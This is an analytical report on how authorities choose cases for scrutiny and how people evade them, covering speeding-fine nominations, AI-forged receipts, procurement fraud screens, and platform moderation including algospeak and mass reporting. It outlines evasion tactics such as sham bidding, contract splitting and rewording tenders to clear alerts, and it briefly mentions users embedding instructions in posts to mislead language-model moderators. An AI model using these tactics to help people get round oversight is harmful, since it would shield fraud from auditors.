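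When penalties build up with each offence, people have a reason to put the next offence in someone else's name. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied this in Queensland, Australia, where the registered owner of a speeding car receives the fine but can name another person as the driver. The cameras record speed automatically and do not use AI to select drivers for investigation.

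In July 2022, the state raised all its speeding fines. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the penalty from one demerit point to three. A driver with twelve points in three years can lose their licence. Car owners then more often named someone else as the driver, but only in that speed band and only for offences caught by mobile cameras. Mobile cameras may photograph a car from behind, while fixed cameras photograph it from the front, which usually identifies the driver.

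Gauriot and Wisniewska see this increase as a sign of strategic blame-shifting, which is illegal if the owner names someone who wasn't driving. But some of the increase could be honest, since an owner who used to accept a single point for a relative's speeding might insist on naming the relative when the penalty is three.

The tougher penalties also deterred speeding. Among drivers caught by fixed cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 percent. It did not fall noticeably in the bands where only the fine rose. The added demerit points probably caused the drop, but the study can't isolate their effect because the fine for the 11–12 km/h band also rose unusually sharply, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars.

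False nominations would corrupt the data as well as weaken the penalty, because a model trained on the records would rate the actual offender as a safe driver and the person named as a dangerous one.

Norwegian couples had a similar opportunity, since they can transfer some deductions between spouses. Løyland and colleagues found no sign that they used it to escape the effects of an audit. After the random audits, deductions fell by NOK 2,635 for the household, compared with NOK 2,135 for the audited person alone, so if anything, spouses became more careful too.

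### AI-made false documents

Audits by post often depend on receipts and letters, which AI has made easier to forge. In August 2026, Norway's tax authority warned that it had found extensive attempts to claim fictitious deductions with false documents made by AI. Its director said these tools made convincing paperwork easier to produce, according to ABC Nyheter's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens* reports that the authority had found more than NOK 2 billion in wrong deductions by then. That figure covers all wrong deductions, and the share backed by AI-made documents is unknown.

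Some of the fraud was organised. By November, the authority had reported five facilitators and twelve taxpayers to the police, according to Utrop's *Hundrevis av somaliere i Skatteetatens søkelys etter omfattende skattejuks* (2026). The authority was also questioning the returns of about 400 people, most of them with a Somali background. This may be because facilitators find clients through people they know. If the authority trained a model on these cases without allowing for that, the model could flag others in the same community who had never used a facilitator.

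The most detailed figures come from company expense claims. AppZen, which sells software for checking them, found no AI-made receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. The share was about 14 percent that September, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that it had reached 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. Gaetano (2026) writes in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that AI has replaced ready-made templates as the main way to fake a receipt.

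These percentages describe the receipts that AppZen caught, so part of the rise could come from better detection. They are also a poor measure of how common fraud is. AppZen's co-founder said that fakes were still an extremely small share of all receipts, according to CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. The 2026 figure is based on 1,471 receipts, averaging about $100, from 745 employees at 174 companies. The co-founder believes that employees choose such small amounts to stay under the limit for automatic approval, which would be another form of bunching.

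When forgery gets cheaper, an agency has to detect more of it to deter people. In the previous section's example of a lender, faking income cost an applicant 0.3, and the lender could deter it by detecting 15 percent of fakes. If AI cut that cost to 0.1, the lender would have to detect 25 percent. An agency that relies on mailed documents might have to inspect more of them closely, which would reduce the cost advantage of postal audits.

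Getting information directly from banks and employers is a better defence where possible. In the Norwegian study of deductions, such third parties reported about NOK 122,000 of the average person's deductions. The person added another NOK 49,000, which is the only part a forged receipt can support.

There is much less evidence that taxpayers use AI to estimate their chance of an audit. One person would struggle to work out a score like Norway's from a single return. A tax preparer with thousands of clients, who can see which returns lead to audits, would have a better chance of learning what affects the score.

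## How are suspect public contracts picked out, and how do bidders and officials respond?

Selection systems for procurement look for tenders written to suit one firm and for bids that rivals seem to have agreed on in advance. In a simulation with Brazilian data, a machine-learning model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as a lottery with the same number of audits. But enforcement can also lead officials to make worse choices. In Chile, audited public bodies later ran fewer auctions, apparently because auctions gave auditors more to find fault with.

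Procurement also differs from tax and welfare because one of the suspects is often an official, who may have some control over the records, the procedure and even the use of the software.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only one bid | The tender suits one firm, or rivals agreed to stay away | Only one firm makes the product |
| Very short deadline | Only a firm with advance notice could prepare a bid | The need is urgent |
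| Value just below a legal limit | An official wants to avoid an auction | The purchase really costs that much |
| The same firm keeps winning | Favouritism, or a cartel that has divided up the market | The firm is good and cheap |
| Bidders share an owner or address | One person controls several bids | Small firms rent offices in one building |
| Bids contain identical passages | One person wrote them all | The bidders used the same template |

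Since every sign has an innocent explanation, most systems check for several at once. The simplest add up the signs, perhaps giving some more weight, and send auditors the tenders with the highest totals. Network analysis links firms through their owners, directors and addresses, and may reveal that three apparent rivals belong to one family. A machine-learning model estimates from past cases which combinations of signs tend to go with corruption, including some that nobody would have thought to write as a rule.

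Collusion screens compare the bids themselves. In cover bidding, a cartel decides who will win and its other members bid too high on purpose. They often bid close to one another but well above the winner. One screen therefore calculates

(*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *s*,

where *b*₁ is the lowest bid, *b*₂ the second lowest and *s* the standard deviation of the losing bids. Bids of 100, 103, 108 and 112 give a value of about 0.7, while bids of 100, 110, 111 and 112 give 10. A high value is a reason to investigate, but a firm with much lower costs than its rivals can produce one honestly.

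Brazil's competition authority searches for such patterns with a tool called Cérebro, which also compares the wording of bids and the hidden data in their files. Dantas and Martins, in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, report that a 2018 operation based on Cérebro's output found suspicious behaviour by 13 companies, including evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs that they had coordinated in more than 4,700.

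### Brazil, the European Union and Ukraine

Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, checks tenders with a tool called Alice. Borges, Belga and colleagues write in *ALICE* that it runs 37 automated tests on about 500 tenders a day. Some tests search the text for clauses that restrict competition, such as a specification so detailed that it favours one supplier. Others check firms against government databases, including lists of companies barred from public contracts, or compare prices with those of earlier purchases. The most serious alerts automatically create a task for an auditor, who decides whether the suspicion is justified. Tests for collusion were still only planned in 2025.

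Alice's main advantage is speed, because it analyses tenders before anyone has won them. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as 8 days, while a conventional one takes 400 on average. In 2020, according to Dantas and Martins, Alice sent 1,276 alerts, and auditors opened 77 preventive audits of tenders worth R$2.69 billion. Public bodies then suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$718 million. This figure doesn't measure savings, since a body can correct a suspended tender and go ahead with the purchase.

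Dantas and Martins, both CGU auditors, examined 17 alerts that Alice raised in 2021 at three state-owned technology firms and found that 13 were false. The sample is tiny and seems to count one tender twice. State-owned firms also buy under a different law from most public bodies, so Alice may do better elsewhere. Even so, corrections to three tenders saved an estimated R$18.4 million, which the two auditors compare to about 60 years of one auditor's salary. Nearly all of the saving came from one data-centre contract. A system with many false alerts can therefore save more than it costs if each alert takes little time to check and a few valid ones save a lot of money.

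The European Commission's Arachne tool combines data on EU-funded projects with public information about the firms involved and scores them for risks such as fraud and conflicts of interest. It sends alerts but does not automatically exclude anyone from funding, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)58* (2025).

Member states do not have to use Arachne. The European Court of Auditors' *Tackling fraud in the RRF* (2026) examined controls on the EU's €650 billion pandemic recovery fund. Of the 86 national bodies that answered its survey, 65 percent used Arachne, 16 percent used a national tool and 19 percent used no data-mining tool. Of the four countries the auditors visited, only Italy made full use of Arachne. Spain's spending bodies relied on a national tool designed to find conflicts of interest, which the auditors considered too narrow. These figures do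 not measure how often an alert uncovers real fraud.

Ukraine publishes its tenders on an open platform, Prozorro. A monitoring tool launched in 2017 began with 16 indicators. Transparency International Ukraine's *The new electronic monitoring tool for ProZorro is launched* (2017) lists among them savings of over 60 percent, suppliers with only one customer, and too many lots in one purchase. A saving that large might mean that an official inflated the estimate, or that the winner expects to raise the price later.

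In 2018 the State Audit Service began checking tenders automatically against 35 indicators. The more indicators a tender triggers, the more likely it is to be audited. *The potential use of AI in public procurement processes in CEE*, by the law firm CMS, states that fraudsters easily adapted to these indicators. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because people can learn from a fixed list what to change. Meanwhile, campaigners trained a model on examples to recognise suspicious tenders. CMS reports that in its first test the model found 26 percent more tenders with an unfairly chosen winner, presumably compared with the fixed indicators.

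### Why confirmed corruption is a poor label

Corruption is rarely proven, so a model trained only on convictions would have almost no examples to learn from. According to the European Court of Auditors, the European Public Prosecutor's Office had investigated 307 cases of suspected fraud involving the recovery fund by the end of 2024. Of these, 32 had reached the trial phase and two had led to convictions.

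Investigations are more numerous, but Italy accounted for 228 of the 307. That may be because Italy has more fraud, looks harder for it, or sends cases straight to the European prosecutor. A model trained on these cases could rate Italian contracts as more corrupt only because Italy investigates more thoroughly, which is another instance of the selective-labels problem.

*Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) uses a technique designed for data with a few known positives and many cases that could be either. In its simplest form, the technique assumes that

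P(known to be corrupt | *x*) = *c* × P(corrupt | *x*),

where *x* stands for a contract's features and *c* is the share of corrupt contracts that come to light. If *c* is the same everywhere, a model that predicts which contracts investigators have caught also ranks the others correctly, even if nobody knows *c*. But if investigators catch a tenth of corrupt contracts in one region and a hundredth in another, the ranking will be wrong.

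Text is another source of evidence. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) searches Ecuadorian procurement text for accusations, partly because reliable labels are scarce. It uses language analysis because keyword searches handle ambiguity and context poorly. But an accusation is weaker evidence than an audit, and a losing bidder may have reason to make a false one.

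### Predicting corruption in Brazilian municipalities

Brazil has unusually good labels because for years it chose municipalities for audit by lottery. From 2003, the CGU drew about 50 to 60 municipalities in each round, excluding those with more than 500,000 inhabitants. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent around two weeks in each municipality checking how it had used federal money, and the CGU published their report.

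Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, used the results of 1,481 audits to train a model to predict corruption from 797 municipal budget items, such as spending on transport and revenue from property tax. The model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It classified 72 percent of test cases correctly. Its predictions of corruption were also right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent for an ordinary linear regression, which was no better than guessing.

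Ash and colleagues then simulated replacing the lottery with audits of the 203 municipalities the model ranked riskiest each year. They also tested a version that ranked municipalities separately by the mayor's party and audited the same share of each party's municipalities. The table shows results for municipalities whose true audit outcome was known.

| | Lottery | Highest risk overall | Highest risk within each party |
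|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that find corruption | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Chance that a corrupt municipality gets an audit in a given year | 3.6% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

The targeted system would need only 111 audits to find as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery found with 203. The version that Ash and colleagues published in 2025 kept the main conclusion, that targeting finds almost twice as many. Targeting could hardly have found more, because the lottery already found corruption in nearly half of its audits and perfect targeting would only have raised that share to 100 percent.

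Requiring the model to treat the parties equally had almost no downside. Without that rule, it would have selected mayors from two of the parties for audit more often and mayors from a third, the PMDB, less often. It also somewhat underestimated corruption in PMDB municipalities. An opposition party might well have seen such differences as political, even if nobody had intended them.

In the simulation's main test, the model could have been trained on the same municipality's budget from another year. When Ash and colleagues held out whole municipalities, the probability that the model would rank a corrupt case above a clean one fell from 0.77 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The 2021 version reports that targeting still produced gains under this stricter test, but the lower figure is a better guide to how well the model ranks municipalities that were not in its training data. The lottery is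 also a weak benchmark, because experienced auditors would presumably do better than chance, and in Senegal inspectors did better than a risk score.

The simulation also assumes that mayors don't react. Under a lottery, every mayor of an eligible municipality risks an audit. If the CGU audited only the municipalities with the highest scores, a corrupt mayor whose municipality had a low score would be safe and might steal more. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some random audits, both to deter such mayors and to provide data for retraining. In 2016 the government began choosing some municipalities for audit by a risk score.

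### How audits changed behaviour in Brazil

The lottery also makes it possible to measure how officials respond to an audit. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* reports that municipalities with a previous audit had 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption than those without one. The researchers attribute this mainly to mayors seeing a greater legal risk, and they found no effect on mismanagement. *Audits and the Quality of Government* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2020) found that audited municipalities used fewer staff to provide a given level of services and used less discretion in choosing those staff.

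Ash and colleagues used their model to follow municipalities year by year. Three years after an audit that found corruption, the predicted probability of corruption was about 13 percentage points lower than just before the audit. It did not fall significantly after audits that found none. Similarly, the Norwegian taxpayers changed their claims mainly when the authority corrected them. But the model uses only budget data, so the drop could mean either that mayors stopped stealing or that they learned to keep less suspicious accounts.

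### Avoiding auctions in Chile

Chile's audits had a less welcome effect. A public body there can buy through an open auction or, under certain exceptions, directly from a supplier it picks. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied purchases in 2011 and 2012. The national comptroller's selection process had cut-offs above which it audited a larger share of public bodies. As in the Norwegian study of deductions, the economists compared cases just above and just below a cut-off. Because crossing it only made an audit more likely, they calculated

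effect of an audit = jump in the outcome at the cut-off / jump in the share of bodies audited.

For example, if auctions were 2 percentage points less common just above the cut-off and audits were 20 points more common, an audit would reduce the use of auctions by 10 points.

Gerardino and colleagues found that audited bodies shifted heavily from auctions to direct contracts, although the government was encouraging auctions at the time. The bodies justified more than half of the shift as emergencies, the exception known to be most open to overuse. Competition fell, and more contracts went to local firms, small firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Total spending didn't change, but prices rose substantially among the products the economists could compare.

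The likely cause was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions but only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. In practice, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions. If an official makes a mistake in 2 percent of steps, for example, an auditor has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one mistake with 10 checks and a 33 percent chance with 20, so even an honest official has a reason to choose the procedure with fewer steps.

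Formal penalties were rare, but officials also worried about their careers and reputations. In a survey, 73 percent said the overall consequences of an infraction would be at least as bad as losing 5 percent of the next year's income. Officials also said that an audit disrupted their work very little, which counts against another explanation the economists considered, that audits had left officials too busy to organise auctions.

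No AI chose these audits, but one could make the problem worse if it were trained on the number of infractions per contract. It would rate auctions as riskier than direct contracts and send auditors to more of them, giving officials even more reason to avoid auctions. Counting infractions per check would reduce this bias. Gerardino and colleagues suggest changing the checklists, or using different audit rates and penalties for each procedure.

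### Splitting contracts and adding sham bidders

Officials can avoid an auction by claiming an emergency or by splitting the purchase. If the law requires an auction above $50,000, an official who needs $90,000 of road signs can buy $45,000 worth in March and the rest in April. This resembles how American companies kept their reported assets just below $10 million, except that an official can split a purchase into as many contracts as needed, while a company has only one total to adjust.

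Software can catch simple splitting by adding up what each body spends on similar goods over a year. The official might respond by describing the second batch differently or buying it from another firm with the same owner. The software would then also need product categories and ownership data. The software would also flag a school that bought chairs twice because enrolment had unexpectedly risen.

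Sham bidders can defeat an even simpler rule, which flags tenders with a single bid. The favoured firm can ask a friend to submit a second, higher bid, so that the tender looks competitive and isn't flagged. A collusion screen might catch the pair through identical wording or a shared address. But sham bidders can change their prices freely, because they don't want to win. The cartel in the earlier example could bid 100, 103, 108 and 112 and pass the price screen without giving up any profit. Links between owners are harder to disguise than prices, though a front man can hide them.

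A firm can also win a contract honestly and renegotiate it afterwards, when most tender checks are over. StateWatch, a Ukrainian watchdog, helped introduce indicators for changes to signed contracts. It reviewed 26 contracts, worth UAH 23.36 billion, at the State Logistics Operator, which buys for the armed forces, and found that all of them had at least two amendments to important terms. A military buyer has many honest reasons to change a contract during a war, so the amendments warrant investigation but do not prove abuse.

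### When the state investigates itself

Unlike taxpayers, public bodies can sometimes decide whether the software that screens them is used. National authorities supply much of Arachne's data and decide which staff can use it. The European Court of Auditors found weaknesses in how countries did this. A body that uploads incomplete records can, intentionally or not, make its own contracts look safer.

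Officials also decide what to do with alerts. In Brazil, only 77 of the 1,276 alerts in 2020 led to a preventive audit. Many of the rest were probably false, but if about a quarter of all alerts were valid, as in the small sample from the following year, around 300 tenders deserved attention. Some of the unaudited valid alerts may have involved minor faults or gone to staff who had no time. The totals don't show whether an auditor rightly dismissed an alert or somebody ignored it to protect a colleague.

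The people under scrutiny may receive the alerts themselves. At the end of 2024, about 26 percent of Alice's 891 users worked in bodies that the CGU audits. The CGU also plans to show alerts to officials on the government's purchasing site while they are still drafting a tender. That would help honest officials correct mistakes early, but it would also let a dishonest official reword a tender until the alert disappeared, even though the CGU keeps the details of its tests secret to prevent evasion.

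Governments may also have little reason to report what they find. By the end of 2024, six member states had reported 51 suspected frauds involving the recovery fund to the Commission, while the European prosecutor had investigated 307. One reason for the gap was that the countries the auditors visited generally didn't report fraud in projects they had left out of their payment requests.

Outsiders can make up for some of this. Losing bidders have a reason to complain about an unfair auction, though a public body that buys directly also avoids their scrutiny. Because Ukraine publishes its tenders and contracts, groups like StateWatch can run their own checks without asking the officials they are checking.

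## How do platforms choose posts for review, and how do users evade them?

Large platforms use software for most removals and human moderators mainly for uncertain cases and posts that could do serious harm. Users often get around the software by altering words or replacing them with images. Many people who break no rules do the same, because they believe certain words will reduce their audience. Platforms sometimes restrict harmless posts, but it is much less certain that they penalise the particular words people avoid.

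Platform users also learn what triggers review faster than taxpayers or officials do. A taxpayer may wait a year or more to find out whether a claim will lead to an audit, while a user whose post disappears can reword it and try again within minutes.

### From a score to a decision

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), filed under the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), describes three kinds of software that may check a new post on Facebook. Rate limits stop accounts that act too quickly to be human. Matching tools compare the post with content Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually remove exact or near copies. Classifiers estimate how likely the post is to break a particular rule.

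If a classifier is nearly certain, it may remove the post without anybody looking at it, as Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains. It can also demote a post, which means showing it to fewer people. Less certain cases join a queue for human moderators. Meta ranks the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A simple version of such a ranking would be

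priority = chance of a violation × harm if it is one × expected views.

Suppose a post is 90 percent likely to be spam, has a harm rating of 1 and will probably get 1,000 views. Multiplying these gives a priority of 900. A possible threat of violence with the same expected views, a 20 percent chance of being real and a harm rating of 50 scores 10,000, so the moderator sees it first, although it is probably innocent. Platforms that rank posts this way, like tax agencies that choose audits for yield, accept a lower hit rate to catch the cases that matter most.

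The moderator decides whether the post breaks a rule and, if it does, records which one. The author can appeal, and so can a person who reported a post that Meta left up. In the EU, a user who loses the appeal can then go to an independent dispute body.

When a platform removes a post automatically, no person investigates it first. People are therefore least likely to examine the highest-scoring posts before removal, whereas at a tax authority a high score normally means that a person will examine the return.

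### Machines and moderators in 2026

Facebook relies on software more to enforce some rules than others. The table shows its removals of ordinary posts in the EU from January to June 2025, with percentages calculated from Meta's filing.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Appeals that led Meta to restore the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
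| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Software can recognise a naked body or a copied advertisement fairly easily, but whether a remark is bullying often depends on who says it to whom. Appeals against nudity removals succeeded far more often than appeals over the three kinds of abusive speech. This may mean software makes more mistakes, or that people whose photos are wrongly removed are more likely to appeal.

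TikTok relies on software even more. It removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down 41 percent from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also reported that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within months.

Meta is now giving uncertain cases to large language models too. The models have replaced half of all requests for human review, and the company aims to have them do 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people will still write the policies, evaluate the models and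 make the most consequential decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

### How reliable are the filings?

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports with totals and to submit a separate statement of reasons to a public database for each restriction they impose. The reports and the database should agree. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) used 630 million database entries to check whether they did for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025.

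Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest each reported close to the same number of actions taken on their own initiative under their own rules as they entered in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content but entered only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million and entered 150,000. X reported nearly 21 million but had no matching entries in the database.

The database's information about automation is no better. X marked almost all of its entries as manual, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no entries as fully automated. The database therefore can't confirm automation figures like those in the table above.

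Accuracy figures need even more care. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100 percent after rounding, a precision (hit rate) of 96 percent and a recall (the share of violations caught) of 52 percent. The accuracy figure means little because the vast majority of posts break no rule. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content, which would mean that its software missed about 998 of every 1,000 violations, but it seems likelier that YouTube calculated the figure differently from the other platforms.

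TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the same period were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. But Maynard calculates from the official filings in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that TikTok reversed 46 percent of the 15.4 million complaints it decided. That is about 7.1 million reversals, or just under 3 percent of the 259 million own-initiative actions that TikTok reported. The 97.6 percent figure implies a similar error rate, 2.4 percent, so TikTok may be counting a decision as correct unless somebody gets it reversed. That error rate would then leave out every mistake that nobody appealed.

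A platform could also distort its figures on purpose. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation of a regulated company, one strategy was to base unfavourable reports on a smaller sample. This widened the margin of error that the auditor had to allow, which hid a small exaggeration. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed it. Trujillo and colleagues' comparison does not show that platforms do this, and many of the mismatches look more like poor record-keeping.

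### Coded words and images

People use altered or substitute words, which linguists call "algospeak", to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex". Some users avoid naming a person, so that a search for the name won't find the post. Others put the words in an image or a sound, or use a picture whose meaning only insiders know.

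Banning a term can make harmful posts harder to detect. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms that promote eating disorders, and users respond by inventing replacements and conveying part of the meaning through images and music, which a text filter can't detect. These codes also change quickly. Korean pop imagery, for instance, was less commonly associated with pro-eating disorder videos before the early 2020s. A classifier trained on older examples would miss this association, while one trained on newer examples might flag ordinary Korean pop fans.

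Disguising a message to evade software may also make it harder for people to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with seven language models and 700 examples of English-language misinformation about COVID-19, using five levels of alteration. The models detected the misinformation less often when its wording was more heavily disguised, but the disguised terms also became harder to understand.

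This limits people who want to reach the general public, such as someone spreading a false rumour, more than it limits a closed group whose members have already learned the code. The experiment had no human readers, so its results may not reflect what people would understand.

New codes spread easily because viewers can learn one from any post that uses it and copy it the same day. Codes can also outlast the rule they were meant to avoid. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* examines altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the creators were also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where the rules are stricter. They may have copied some of the altered captions to YouTube along with the videos, though the changes served no purpose there.

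Other users move to private groups or encrypted messages. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the platform normally can't read a message unless somebody in the conversation reports it. Public data show little about how many people do this, partly because a platform sees only that they have stopped posting. Organised offenders can also move physically. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". As pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia grew, similar operations appeared in other countries.

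### Avoiding words without breaking rules

Much algospeak comes from people who have nothing to hide. A teacher might write "seggs education" because she expects fewer people to see her post if she spells it correctly. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a study of TikTok, found that creators used such substitutes most often for words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sexuality, but that the habit had spread beyond these subjects as a meme. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024) describes interviews and examples in which people of all backgrounds censored their own language, but those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

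*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people. Surveys like this are good evidence of what users believe and how it affects them. They can't establish why a post did badly, because the user sees only its view count, not the platform's reasons.

Users call hidden demotion "shadowbanning", and their ways of detecting it are weak. In a 2022 survey cited by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), 44 percent of those who thought it had happened to them had noticed a drop in engagement, and 42 percent had checked whether a second account could see their posts. But engagement also drops when a topic becomes less popular or a video is dull. Checking from a second account is a little better, but a personalized feed may leave out a post for ordinary reasons.

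Before the 2022 US elections, the advocacy group Accelerate Change tested whether TikTok videos got fewer views when the speaker said words such as "midterms" aloud. It made pairs of nearly identical videos, 20 in all according to Gizmodo. In one version the speaker said the words, and in the other they appeared on a handwritten sign. The versions with signs got three times as many views. The group's president told Tubefilter (2022) that TikTok was "suppressing more than 65% of voting video views", which restates the same ratio. With so few videos, a couple of popular ones could have produced much of the gap. Viewers may also have preferred the signs.

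The best evidence that platforms demote posts comes from Meta's own records. Its 2025 filing lists about 10.2 million demotions of Facebook posts in the EU in six months, 88 percent of them for fact-checked misinformation. In the other categories, users appealed 219,000 demotions, and Meta lifted 56 percent of those. So Facebook does sometimes demote harmless posts, and users who suspect it are sometimes right. These figures don't show that a particular word triggers a demotion, and they don't cover TikTok.

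Users also seem to learn very little from demotion without notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, in which filtering offensive content changed how many people saw it but not how users behaved. An earlier study of Facebook comments, which the Nextdoor paper cites, found that removing a comment and telling its author made similar comments less likely, while silently filtering it had no significant effect. Users can't adapt to a penalty they don't notice, but others avoid harmless words because they suspect hidden penalties.

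### Mass reporting

Anyone can report a post, so users can use the selection system against each other. In mass reporting, a group reports someone's posts together, hoping that the platform will remove the posts or suspend the account. Tip-offs to a tax office can also be malicious, but sending hundreds of them takes much more effort.

Facebook has some protection against mass reporting. Meta doesn't list the number of reports among the main factors that decide a post's place in the queue. When people report a post as illegal under the DSA, a human reviews it, and any duplicate reports get the same decision. Extra reports therefore don't create more chances of a mistake, but if the first reviewer is wrong, the duplicates get the same wrong decision.

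Reports about many of a person's posts are more dangerous than reports about one. If reviewers wrongly remove 3 percent of acceptable posts, a person with one acceptable post reported has a 3 percent chance of losing it. A person with 30 reported has a 60 percent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.97³⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. Platforms that suspend accounts after repeated violations can make this worse.

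It is hard to tell how common mass reporting is. Facebook received about 654,000 user notices of illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and it removed or restricted content in response to only 19 percent of them. Many of the others probably came from people who misunderstood the law or sincerely disagreed with Meta. Notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise, led to action 79 percent of the time. That figure excludes 339 notices that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action.

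Platforms can suspend people who repeatedly send unfounded reports, but they rarely do. By Maynard's count, the largest platforms issued 438 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, compared with 1.65 million for unfounded complaints about the platforms' own decisions, 1.5 million of them on YouTube. Abuse of reporting could be rare, or platforms could care far more about stopping people who burden their appeals staff.

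### Appeals as training labels

Meta uses every decision by a human reviewer to train its technology. Meta's language models also learned from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Appeals are useful training data because somebody has looked at the post twice, and because they reveal mistakes that the model would otherwise have learned from the first decision.

But appeals are selective labels. Facebook received about one appeal for every ten posts it removed in the first half of 2025, with 23 appeals per 100 removals for bullying and fewer than 4 for spam. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and users appeal 30 percent of these removals in the first language but only 5 percent in the second. Even if every appeal succeeds, the model receives 300 corrections in the first language and 50 in the second. If it treats the remaining removals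 as correct, it will learn much less about its mistakes in the second language, which can create a feedback loop.

Whether people appeal also depends on how easy it is to appeal. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

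The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years. That rate can't be applied to moderation as a whole, since people presumably appeal more often when they think they are right. Outside reviews are even less representative. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, overturned 52 percent of the removals it was able to review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers more than 24,000 disputes in a year. However, Courthouse News reports that campaign groups submitted large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic posts that platforms had left online. A model trained on such cases would learn most about the subjects that organised groups care about.

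A successful appeal doesn't always correct the label, either. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that the company funds, considered a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man. Somebody had wrongly added it to Meta's bank of forbidden images, so matching software removed it whenever anyone posted it. The Verge reported that 98 percent of the 215 people who appealed won, which restored their posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

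### Language models as moderators

A language model can use more context than a keyword filter, so it is more likely to tell a threat from a joke or recognise a new spelling. Meta says that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and can follow changing slang, emoji and code words. In early tests, they caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Heise online reports smaller average gains across Meta's internal tests, where the systems made 13 percent fewer errors than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Meta staff have complained that the rollout is too fast, that the models hide harmless posts and that the company lacks good measures of how well the models perform. Meta rejects the criticism.

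A model that understands language better is harder to evade by rewording a post, but rewording can still work. The models in the *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* experiment also detected less as the wording changed more. Because the post is part of a language model's input, users may add instructions meant to mislead the model, a risk that a later section covers.

Results from live use are hard to interpret. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. It also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

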